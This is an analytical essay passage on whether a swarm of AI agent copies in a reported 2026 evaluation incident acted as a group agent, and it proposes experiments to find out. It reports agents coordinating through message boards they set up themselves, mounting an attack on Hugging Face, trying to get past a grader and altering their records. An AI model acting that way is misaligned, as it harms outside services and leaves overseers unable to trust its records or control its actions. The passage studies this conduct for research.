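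In *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization* (2026), the economist Luis Garicano compares the group to a firm, describing a "hierarchical society" with one agent as its boss. A real hierarchy would strengthen the case for group agency, because a chief executive is a kind of decision procedure. But the supposed boss (the founder's successor) could not enforce its assignments, which makes this the least accurate part of the description. Garicano is more accurate when he warns in his subtitle that one cannot align an organisation one agent at a time. That would also be true of a tribe or a market, so it does not depend on the group being an agent.

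OpenAI concluded that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". No person or company is perfectly coherent either, so this leaves open whether the swarm was an imperfectly coherent intelligence. David Rein, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, called the agents "a complex mini-society of AIs" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). That description seems to fit the evidence best. A society can contain friendships, feuds, projects and short-lived organisations, and nobody expects it to reach decisions as a single agent.

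### The trouble with copies

Copies of one model share every habit that training gave them, so a thousand of them in similar situations will do similar things without any common plan. Two unconnected clocks will likewise strike noon together if someone has set them to the same time.

For two isolated copies, we can write this as

$$P(a_1, a_2 \mid \theta, h_1, h_2) = P(a_1 \mid \theta, h_1)\,P(a_2 \mid \theta, h_2)$$

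where θ stands for the shared weights, h₁ and h₂ for the two contexts, and a₁ and a₂ for the next actions. Once we know the weights and the contexts, one copy's action tells us nothing more about the other's. The equation also holds, at any given moment, for copies that exchange messages, because a message from another agent can only have an effect by entering a context. Anything that makes a group of copies more than a collection must therefore lie in how their contexts came to contain what they do.

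This makes striking cases of agreement less impressive. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined the attack. Suppose that any copy of the research model would join 90% of the time after learning that the attack worked. If OpenAI had put the news into 533 separate contexts with no way to reply, about 480 agents would have joined, close to the number that did in July. The agents needed the board to get the news, but they may have reacted to it in the same way without having a collective goal.

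The incident is direct evidence that copies reach the same idea separately. Agents founded two boards without knowing of each other, invented the mailbox at least twice, and found several ways to alter their records. An observer who saw only the results could easily have mistaken these for coordinated campaigns.

Copies also make List and Pettit's standard easier to meet by accident. Suppose each of a group's 1,200 members has a 65% chance of accepting p and an independent 65% chance of accepting q. Large majorities will accept each proposition, but only about 42% will accept both, so a group that decides by majority vote is almost certain to accept p and accept q while rejecting "p and q". If the members are copies that have read the same notes, most of them will accept both propositions or reject both, and the contradiction disappears even though the group has no way of making itself consistent.

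Running the same model does not by itself make the 1,200 instances a single agent, because shared weights do not guarantee a shared goal. If every copy is disposed to make its own task succeed, then copy A wants A's task to succeed and copy B wants B's, just as two people with identical tastes may both want the last seat on a train. The July agents overwrote one another's work despite being mostly the same model. From the start they shared an obstacle, the grader they imagined, so they had parallel goals that a single discovery could satisfy. Parallel goals look the same as a joint goal until some agents get what they need. If one agent had found a way past the grader that worked only for its own task, what it did next would have helped show which kind of goal it had.

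### Experiments that would help decide

Since the two explanations predict so much of the same behaviour, researchers would have to change something that affects them differently.

| Change | If only the members have goals | If the group has a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Replace some members, including coordinators | Projects continue where newcomers find them useful for their own tasks | Others fill the missing roles and the projects continue |
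| Replace copies with a different model | Aims and roles change with the new model's habits | Aims and roles mostly persist |
| Let agents read news but not reply | Agents still change course together | Shared plans break down |
| Reward a result that helps the group but no member | Agents ignore it | Agents work towards it |

These are tendencies rather than strict predictions, because a group may have a goal but pursue it badly. The July incident included rough versions of the first three changes, but nobody designed them as tests.

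The founder's hand-over to its successor is weak evidence that the group can replace members it loses, because the two had the same task and the successor had its own reason to continue. A harsher test came on 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face lost all of its main coordinators and faded. This suggests that the group could not replace them, but it had also lost many ordinary members and had found little that helped with the grader, which might also explain why the attack faded. A fair test would run the same evaluation many times, stopping the coordinators in half of the runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in the other half.

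The group also contained more than one model. Wijk and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol also produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts (about 10%) in the broader set that OpenAI found by searching for use of the board. If both figures are right, Sol agents that found the board were less likely to join the attack than copies of the research model that found it, which would suggest that the model mattered as well as the group. But the first figure is approximate, and the two sets of agents may have had different tasks and budgets. Sol also comes from the same developer as the research model, so adding another company's model would make it much easier to separate the effects of shared training from those of shared purpose. Researchers have mixed models from different companies in Emergence AI's simulated town and in the number-guessing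 game, but they measured crimes in the town and wins in the game, not whether a project survived a change of model.

OpenAI cut the channel by accident when it erased the first board. Messages quickly returned, which looks like a group re-forming, but a habit each copy learned in training would also explain it. The SwarmWorld experiment cut the channel on purpose by including agents that worked in isolation, and De Marzo and colleagues changed what agents received by adding stubborn ones that never changed their opinion. Both experiments found that contact changes what a population does, but neither was designed to test whether the population had a goal.

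The most useful change would be to reward something that benefits only the group. The volunteers in July come close, but most believed they had already failed, so they gave up little by volunteering. An experimenter could instead give each agent a task it can solve, then announce that the group gains if the agents compile, say, a complete log of resets on the board, which no agent needs for its own task. Some agents might help only because they do whatever a peer asks. To check for this, another agent could ask for a favour that benefits it alone and damages the log. An agent that does whatever it is asked would agree to both requests, while one committed to the group's project should refuse the favour.

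This would still not rule out a crowd of individuals who each happen to care about the log. To test for that, researchers could turn the voting example into an experiment. Three copies of a model get different evidence, so that A accepts p and q, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q. They then have to decide on a plan that depends on both. If the group repeatedly recognises the conflict, settles it by some rule and sticks to the result even when most members would have chosen otherwise, it has a view that shared weights cannot explain. Researchers could run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol with only three instances and a message board.
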